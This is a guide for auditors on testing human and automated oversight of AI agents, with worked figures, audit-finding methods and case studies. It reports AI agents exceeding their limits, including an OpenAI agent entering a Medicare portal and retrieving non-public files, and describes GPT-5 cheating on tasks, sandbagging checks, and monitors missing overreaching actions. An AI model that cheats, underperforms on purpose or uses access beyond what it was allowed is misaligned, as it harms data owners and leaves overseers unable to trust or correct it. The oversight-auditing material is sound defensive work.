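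Officials from five other agencies described different approaches. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously, while the National Institutes of Health is building a common platform that applies its data and spending policies to AI tools. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may use AI. The Library of Congress limits the number of AI experiments it supports and has staff assigned to the operational work.

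Training users and choosing models carefully can prevent mistakes, but these steps do not let an agency see what an agent did. Rojas's conditions come closer to replacing case-by-case review, but they were one official's view. A shortage of staff does not exempt a high-impact use from OMB's practice on human oversight, so an auditor who is told that nobody is available to review the outputs should ask for the waiver and a written description of what the agency does instead.

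### Actions per hour and reviewer hours

Suppose the invented benefits agency adds an agent that requests documents, updates claim records and writes letters. It carries out 2,000 actions an hour around the clock, or 48,000 a day. The share that people can check is

share checked = reviewer hours × actions checked per hour ÷ actions taken

At 30 seconds per action, checking all 48,000 of the agent's daily actions would take 400 hours. The 20 caseworkers have a combined 30 hours of review time a day, so they could check 7.5% of the actions if they stopped reviewing recommendations. To check every action, the agency would need 267 caseworkers on the same roster. An auditor can calculate this from the roster and the agent's log before interviewing anyone.

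More staff would not solve the whole problem, because steps that each look reasonable can add up to harm. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that risk can build up over a long interaction, and that an agent's small misreading can lead it to alter data or permissions. The chance of error also grows with the number of actions. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 50-action task has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error. Reviewers should therefore examine some tasks from start to finish, not only isolated actions.

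Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. Where people cannot check each action, they can still limit what the agent may do, examine a sample of its actions, respond to automated alerts and stop the system, and an auditor can test each of these controls.

### Permissions and approval prompts

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that an agent only propose actions and that separate software decide whether to allow them. Low-risk actions can go ahead automatically. A person confirms medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. To test the design, the auditor can have a copy of the agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action and see whether the software blocks it. Telling the agent not to do something is a weaker control, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction.

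A list of permissions that only grows is a sign that nobody is managing it. Staff notice when an agent lacks a permission it needs, but an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble. The auditor should request the history of permissions granted and removed, and compare it with what the agent has used. The invented agency's agent started with 12 permissions and now has 31. Nobody has removed any, and the agent used only 14 in the past quarter. Some of the other 17 may be for yearly tasks, such as adjusting benefit rates, but the agency should withdraw any that no one can connect to a current task.

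Approving prompts can also become a habit. In March 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, reported that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which can be a sensible way to supervise an agent.

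An approval rate of 93% is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since most requests may deserve approval. The auditor can learn more from how long people take to answer and whether they open the details first. For a direct measure, the auditor can use a test copy to plant a few requests that clearly exceed the agent's task and check whether people reject them.

The number of prompts matters too. If the invented agency's agent asked for confirmation of 2% of its actions, each caseworker would get 48 prompts a day. At one minute each, these would take up more than half of the 90 minutes the caseworker already needs for 30 recommendations. Caseworkers would have little choice but to approve prompts without checking them. The agency could let the agent carry out the safest of these actions without asking, so that people have time to check the rest.

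### Samples and alerts

Organisations often report how many actions staff checked, but this number can stay constant while the share of actions checked falls. The invented agency checks 480 of the agent's actions a day, or 1%. If the agent's workload doubled and staff still checked 480 actions a day, the share would fall to 0.5% without any change in the agency's monthly report.

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on the number of actions checked, so reviewing a smaller share of actions does not in itself make the estimated error rate less accurate. But people can correct only the errors they see. Suppose an agency's AI system takes 48,000 actions a day and 48 of them cause harm. A 1% sample would contain about one harmful action every two days, and the agency would miss the other 99%. It makes sense to check every high-risk action and sample the rest. The auditor should calculate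 the share reviewed at each level of risk, since a fall in the overall share may reflect only growth in harmless actions such as opening files.

Automated monitors can examine all 48,000 actions, but people still have to deal with the alerts. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. It would produce about 523 alerts a day, of which 43 would be real. Staff who find that 11 out of 12 alerts are false may stop reading them carefully.

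If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, 523 alerts need about 44 hours of work. Two people on eight-hour shifts could investigate 192. If the log lists all 523 as closed, staff spent less than two minutes on each on average, or closed many unread. The auditor should check whether anyone opened the alerts before closing them. Closing a batch of alerts together can be legitimate, because one software fault may set off hundreds and a single investigation can resolve them all, but there should then be a record of that investigation.

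The auditor should also ask who can change the monitor's threshold. Managers can clear a backlog of alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, and the resulting drop looks like an improvement. A sound request for such a change includes an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitor would then miss.

### Someone on duty

An agent that works at night needs someone available to stop it then. The auditor can compare the hours in the agent's log with the duty roster, then send a test alert when the office is empty. In the stop drill, the hypothetical agency took 65 minutes to switch off its recommendation system. At 2,000 actions an hour, the agent would have taken almost 2,200 in that time.

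A small organisation that cannot pay for a night shift can run the agent only during office hours, or have it pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert within a few minutes. Both options are safer than relying on an untested on-call list.

### Who checks the monitor

Automated monitoring can exceed human review in some respects, because it can cover every action without fatigue and apply the same test at any hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. It also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

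Monitors also miss things. Anthropic built one to take over many of the approvals in Claude Code. In March 2026, the company reported that the monitor blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be close to 30%. Still, a person who approves nearly every request from habit would probably miss more.

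A monitor that performs well in an audit may not keep doing so. In experiments described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. An organisation that upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor may therefore weaken its oversight. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record, so a monitor that relies on it also needs other evidence.

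Automation moves the oversight problem to whoever checks the monitor, but that person's job is more manageable. One person cannot read 48,000 actions a day but can run 1,000 cases with known answers through the monitor after every update and calculate its detection and false alarm rates. The monitor can also be tested repeatedly without the fatigue or resentment that caseworkers may feel.

Checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through is much less informative. In the invented agency, the monitor would let through more than 47,000 actions a day, about five of them harmful. Someone who checked 480 of these actions daily would find a harmful one about every 20 days, which is too seldom to show whether the monitor was getting worse. As in tests of reviewers, the known cases should include real past errors, because a team that tests the monitor only on errors it was designed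 to catch will overestimate how well it works.

The auditor should ask for the monitor's latest test results, the pass mark and the name of the person responsible for the monitor. If the agent's supplier also provides the monitor and only the supplier has tested it, the organisation is relying on the supplier's word that the monitor works.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files.

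The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them. The table combines that timeline with details from the Guardian that appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Dates and times are Australian.

| Date | Who knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
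| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | No one, as far as the documents show | The agent entered the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It recorded the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI | It emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | It found the email in a daily check of the inbox |
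| 14 September | Other technology executives at Services Australia | The security chief told them of a potential vulnerability |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and notified it |
| About 19 September | Prime minister's office, AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials | They learned of the incident nine days after the email |
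| 22 September | | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details |

By 24 September the public also knew about the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI had told Services Australia that it found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

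The breach happened before dawn in Australia, but it was late morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so an empty office does not convincingly explain why OpenAI failed to notice it. A later review of billions of runs uncovered the breach, so OpenAI had the evidence in its own records but took up to 54 days to find it. An auditor would want to know whether an alert fired in June and, if so, who closed it.

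OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the details, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right justifies some delay, but not withholding a short warning that the site's owner could have acted on. Auditors can ask for the organisation's rule on reporting incidents to outsiders. A good rule sets a deadline for a first notice and lets staff send it while important facts are still uncertain.

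The government also delayed, though for less time. The email sat unread for about 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. The team then confirmed the fault within four days, which is reasonable, but the warning took about as long again to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia has been slow to report its own incidents, too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them (71%), the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it.

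Auditors should therefore test how an organisation receives warnings as well as how it sends them. They can reuse the test alarm for internal incidents by sending it to the organisation's published security address on a Friday evening.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When an organisation's own staff cannot check everything its AI does, outsiders have even less information unless the organisation gives them access. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much depends on the terms of that access. They concern the company's claims about risk, not the review of individual decisions.

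In its risk reports, Anthropic considers, among other things, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems. It treats progress at twice the pace from before AI contributed as a warning threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

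The August report concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, although the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR staff reviewed different parts of the report under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

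METR had much more to work with for the part on research speed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training metrics, computing use and test scores for unreleased models.

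Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on records Anthropic had produced, much as an auditor who reads review logs depends on the people who keep them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

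METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. METR could also compare the public and private versions of the report. The public version said AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

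The public wording may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. An auditor with access to both the internal and published versions of a report should compare them line by line, especially near any figure that triggers a duty. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

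Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is plausible, but Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

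METR had, however, secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outside assessor should get the same right in writing before starting work. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a report with nothing removed from one missing its main evidence.

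## Turning indicators into an audit finding

By the end of the fieldwork, an auditor may have dozens of signs of weak oversight, some serious and some with innocent explanations. Managers can't act on such a list, so the auditor has to work out which signs belong together, how bad the problem is and what probably caused it, then write this up so that the organisation can either dispute the finding or fix the problem.

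### The four parts of a finding

Auditors of US federal, state and local programmes use GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. In public auditing, a finding has four parts. The criterion is what should happen, the condition is what does happen, the cause is the reason for the gap, and the effect is the harm or risk that follows.

*Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter from an older edition, describes audit objectives as questions that auditors answer by assessing evidence against criteria. "Do caseworkers reject at least 60% of wrong recommendations?" is a better question than "Is oversight adequate?" because the auditor can tell what evidence would answer it.

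The cause determines what the auditor should recommend. In its audit of the IRS, GAO compared the agency's AI inventory with a policy requiring staff to report all AI (the criterion) and found contracted tools missing (the condition). GAO recommended internal communications clarifying that staff must list contracted tools too. That remedy suits a misunderstanding of the policy, but it would be the wrong one if staff had understood the policy and ignored it.

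The effect in an audit finding can also be a risk. One IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the agency had no plan to fill its skills gaps. GAO concluded that this made the agency's AI efforts more likely to fail, but did not claim that any had failed.

### Signs that confirm each other

A second sign adds to the evidence only if it could have turned out differently from the first. Suppose an auditor starts at odds of 1 to 3 that oversight has failed, then finds a sign that is four times as common in offices where oversight has failed as in offices where it works. The odds rise to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 3, or 84%, but one that only duplicates the first would leave the probability at 57%.

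To tell the difference, the auditor can look for one innocent explanation that would account for both signs.

| Signs | Shared innocent explanation | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews; little total review time per day | The clock starts late | As one sign |
| Short reviews; documents never opened | Reviewers read the files in another program | As one, until the auditor rules this out |
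| Few overrides; few successful appeals | The system is rarely wrong | As one, until the auditor knows the error rate |
| Short reviews; a low score on planted errors | None, since a faulty clock would not make reviewers miss errors | As two |
| Staff disagree about who is responsible; a real alarm reached nobody | None that is likely | As two |

Repeated events can also have a single cause. At the hypothetical benefits agency, one account fault caused all 300 of a caseworker's missing records, so they are not 300 separate signs of neglect.

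Some signs are enough on their own to support a finding of inadequate oversight. If effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, as Sterz and colleagues argue, then it has failed wherever no person can stop the system, reviewers' accounts cannot reject an output, or rejections have no effect. The auditor only has to confirm that one of these conditions exists, for example by running a stop drill. A failed test with planted errors is also enough if the test was sound, because it measures what oversight is supposed to achieve. Fast approvals and blank "reasons" fields are not enough without other evidence.

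### Grading severity

Severity depends on how badly the failure hurts each person, how many people it affects, whether the organisation can undo the harm, and how long the failure has lasted.

Averaging scores for severity of harm, number of people affected, irreversibility and duration can give absurd results. If an auditor scores each from 1 to 4, an error that kills one patient might score 4 for severity, 1 for number affected, 4 for irreversibility and 1 for duration. A misspelt name on 50,000 letters over three years might score 1, 4, 1 and 4. Both average 2.5. It makes more sense to put any severe and irreversible harm in the top grade, and to use the number affected and duration to rank the rest.

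Auditors should also keep severity separate from confidence. If the possible harm is severe but the evidence is weak, they should investigate quickly but not change the grade.

At the invented agency, a wrong recommendation can cost a claimant the money they live on. The agency can repay it later, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime. The failure affects hundreds of people a month. The agency had never tested its caseworkers before, so the auditor can report only that the failure lasted at least through the month of the test. The harm to claimants is enough for the top grade.

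### The invented agency's finding

The main finding for the invented agency could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Before the test, the deputy director set a minimum detection rate of 60% and a maximum false alarm rate of 3%. |
| Condition | Caseworkers rejected 8 of 100 wrong recommendations (8%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 15%) and 9 of 200 correct ones (4.5%, with an interval of 2% to 8%). |
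| Cause | Nobody watched the system's overall performance, so the agency did not notice the problem. The audit has not yet established why caseworkers miss errors. |
| Effect | If 5% of recommendations are wrong, about 552 of the 600 wrong recommendations a month take effect. At the required detection rate, 240 would. |

The auditor should claim only that the detection minimum was breached. The false alarm rate is also above its 3% limit, but the interval includes 3%, so chance could explain the excess.

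The effect needs a comparison because even good reviewers miss some errors. A careful team with a detection rate of 70% would let 180 wrong recommendations through a month. The difference of 372 is a fairer measure of the harm to claimants from poor review than the full 552, some of which is due to the system.

The effect, unlike the condition, depends on how often the system is wrong, so the 5% error rate must come from an independent re-examination of a random sample of all recommendations. The supplier's accuracy figures, the override rate and the number of successful appeals are not adequate substitutes. Suppose experts decided 400 randomly chosen claims without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision, and concluded that the system had been wrong in 20. The true error rate could be from about 3% to 8%, or 360 to 960 wrong recommendations a month. With the uncertainty in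 the detection rate included, the number of wrong recommendations that take effect could be between roughly 300 and 920 a month.

These figures are also reliable only if the planted errors were about as hard to spot as real ones. The auditor can check this by having experts re-examine a sample of confirmed recommendations.

The missing records and the 18-day response to the payroll fault belong in separate findings, because their causes differ and different people can fix them. The auditor should show the agency the draft and print its reply in the report, since the agency's managers may know of an explanation the auditor missed.

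### From cause to remedy

Reviewers may miss errors because they lack time, authority, training or a usable screen, or because the task is one people cannot do. The auditor can tell these causes apart by changing the working conditions and planting new errors.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it | Remedy | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The same team catches most errors without a time limit | Fewer cases or more reviewers | One month after the new roster starts |
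| Authority | Reviewers identify the errors in private but confirm them at work | Remove the rule, target or manager's instruction that discourages overrides | One month after the change |
| Training | Experienced experts catch the errors on the same screen, but the team does not | Practice on the kinds of error the team missed | One month after the course, and again after six |
| Interface | The team catches the errors with the full file on paper, but not on screen | Put the decisive documents next to the recommendation | On a test copy before release, then after one month |
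| Impossible task | Experts with the full file and unlimited time miss the errors too | Change the system or stop using it for these decisions | Before anyone uses the new version on real cases |

More than one cause may apply. At the invented agency, the median review took 40 seconds when the roster allowed 3 minutes, so lack of time may not be the cause, though it seems the obvious one. If the slower half of the reviews do not use up the remaining time, doubling the allowance may change nothing. The auditor should first ask caseworkers what else they do in those 90 minutes.

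Training does not change how many cases the deployer gives each person to review, though it is a tempting remedy because it is cheap and easy to document. The AI Act encourages training by requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

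While the invented agency waits for a retest, claimants continue to lose money. Over three months, about 1,650 more wrong recommendations would take effect. If the agency suspended the system completely, it would have to review the claims another way or keep paying about 11,400 claims a month that ought to end. Meanwhile, the agency could reasonably suspend the kinds of recommendation in which experts found the most errors and have a second person review the rest before any payment stops. It should also reopen past decisions of the same kinds without waiting for claimants to appeal.

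### Improve the oversight or stop using the system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that remedies like these are enough. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests people can't do so reliably. Explanations of an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

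Green's deeper objection is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Requiring oversight that does not work can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argues that a score is pointless unless it can change decisions, and that if it does change them, the score itself needs to be good enough. Oversight rules also shift blame to frontline staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

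Green would therefore require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight afterwards. The agency should not use the algorithm to assist people's decisions without good evidence that it improves them.

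Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from similar evidence, accepting that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. But he responds by designing institutions that do not depend on trusting the overseer, much as democracies place checks on officials. At the invented agency, this could mean that caseworkers give reasons for confirming as well as rejecting, that a second person decides a sample of claims independently, and that caseworkers rotate through the job. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly calls for "structured distrust", with verification and challenge throughout a system's life. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux now leads a project on implementing oversight effectively.

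Green and Laux disagree mainly about what an organisation should do while it does not know whether its oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use, while Laux's approach is compatible with running it under stronger checks. They are closer on whether oversight can be improved. Green calls the limits of better oversight an open empirical question and mentions a promising technique, which is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

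Green's argument is most convincing for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer on the day of the decision. In a benefits system, reviewers can check many errors against records. A caseworker doesn't need to predict better than the software to see from a payslip in the file that it counted the same wages twice. An auditor should therefore separate errors that reviewers can check against a fact from those they can judge only by making their own prediction.

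A test on a copy of the system can help to choose between the remedies. The invented agency's auditor could give caseworkers the full file, 6 minutes per case and clear permission to reject recommendations. If they then caught at least 60% of the planted errors with few false alarms, the result would favour Laux's approach. The agency would then have to decide whether to pay for the extra time, because 12,000 reviews a month at 6 minutes each take 1,200 hours instead of 600. If it refused, the test result would not help claimants, and the agency should send caseworkers fewer recommendations or stop using the system.

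If detection stayed near 8% under these conditions, or if experts could not agree which recommendations were wrong, the result would support Green's remedy. The agency should then stop using the system for those decisions until the provider has corrected it. If caseworkers caught the overlooked documents but not the double-counted wages, an automatic check for duplicate wages would help more than further review.

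The auditor should also check whether the AI system and its reviewers together make better decisions than caseworkers who decide without AI. Reviewers might catch 60% of the system's errors and still make worse decisions overall than they did before the agency bought it.

Green's order is safer for a new system, because the agency can run the experiment before anyone loses a payment. For a system already in use, shutting it down has drawbacks that the auditor has to weigh against the harm the system causes. Even a perfect score would not resolve Green's last objection, that some uses are unjust however accurate they are. An auditor can report that reviewers catch most facial recognition errors, but elected representatives have to decide whether the police should scan crowds at all.

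### When the audit itself is weak

Audits can fail for some of the same reasons as the oversight they examine. Private audits and public enforcement under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, provide examples. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), told a city council committee that employers may not use such a tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within one year of its use, and that they must also publish information about the audit.

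Employers hire their own auditors. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid unwelcome results. The audits are also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audits" for them because they measure only one type of bias, by race and gender. A tool that unfairly rejected older applicants could pass, and the audit need not examine whether recruiters read the applications.

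Cornell University researchers found published information from only 18 of 391 employers, according to the state's society of accountants (NYSSCPA, 2024). The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because under the city's rules it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An outsider can't tell from an employer's website how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

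In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

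The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the published bias audits of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP detected about 6% of them. DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. These facts make a clear finding. The law is the criterion, the missed problems are the condition, DCWP's failure to use the workbook or consult the technology office is a likely cause, and the effect is that employers with faulty audits faced no consequences.

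DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The resource constraint may be real, but the lack of evidence means little when most test complaints didn't reach the department. Lost complaints reduce both the number of complaints received and the number of violations found, so the two low numbers don't confirm each other.

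DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It would not research why so few people complain, set up a process to look for violations that no one has complained about, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Without these steps, the measures it accepted still depend largely on applicants knowing that a tool rejected them.

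WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. An auditor would need to repeat the test calls and the review of the 32 companies to find out whether the results have improved.

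Missing access can also weaken an audit. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a legally privileged review of their bias audits, which can help them correct mistakes but may also keep the results confidential. Auditors should disclose gaps in their access, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions, because "We found no evidence of harm" is misleading if the auditor never received the appeal data.

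### Findings left open

Even a good audit finding can fail to bring about all the changes it calls for. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller made three recommendations on how New York City governs AI in its own agencies. A follow-up report in August 2026 found that the city had only partially implemented each of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

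City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city has no complete inventory and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The city said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed out that its March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list is progress, but it can still be incomplete when agencies decide for themselves what to report. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. City Hall said in July that the budget included six posts for the office, but had announced nothing further when the article was published.

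The effect of a problem can grow while the audit finding remains open. GAO recommended in December 2023 that the Department of Veterans Affairs correct its AI inventory. Harris (2025) told Congress in *Veterans Affairs* that the department had still not done so in September 2025, although its reported uses of AI had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. Auditors should therefore recalculate the effect at each follow-up. GAO took a different approach with the Pentagon, suggesting that Congress order it to carry out earlier recommendations.

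Organisations may also close findings too early. "Accepted" means that managers agree, and "implemented" often means only that they did what they promised. The invented agency could prove that all 20 caseworkers had completed a new course, even if they caught no more errors than before. The auditor should close its finding only after the team has reached the 60% minimum on 100 new planted errors, with an acceptable false alarm rate. If the team fails again, the deputy director should have to explain in writing why the agency is still using the system.
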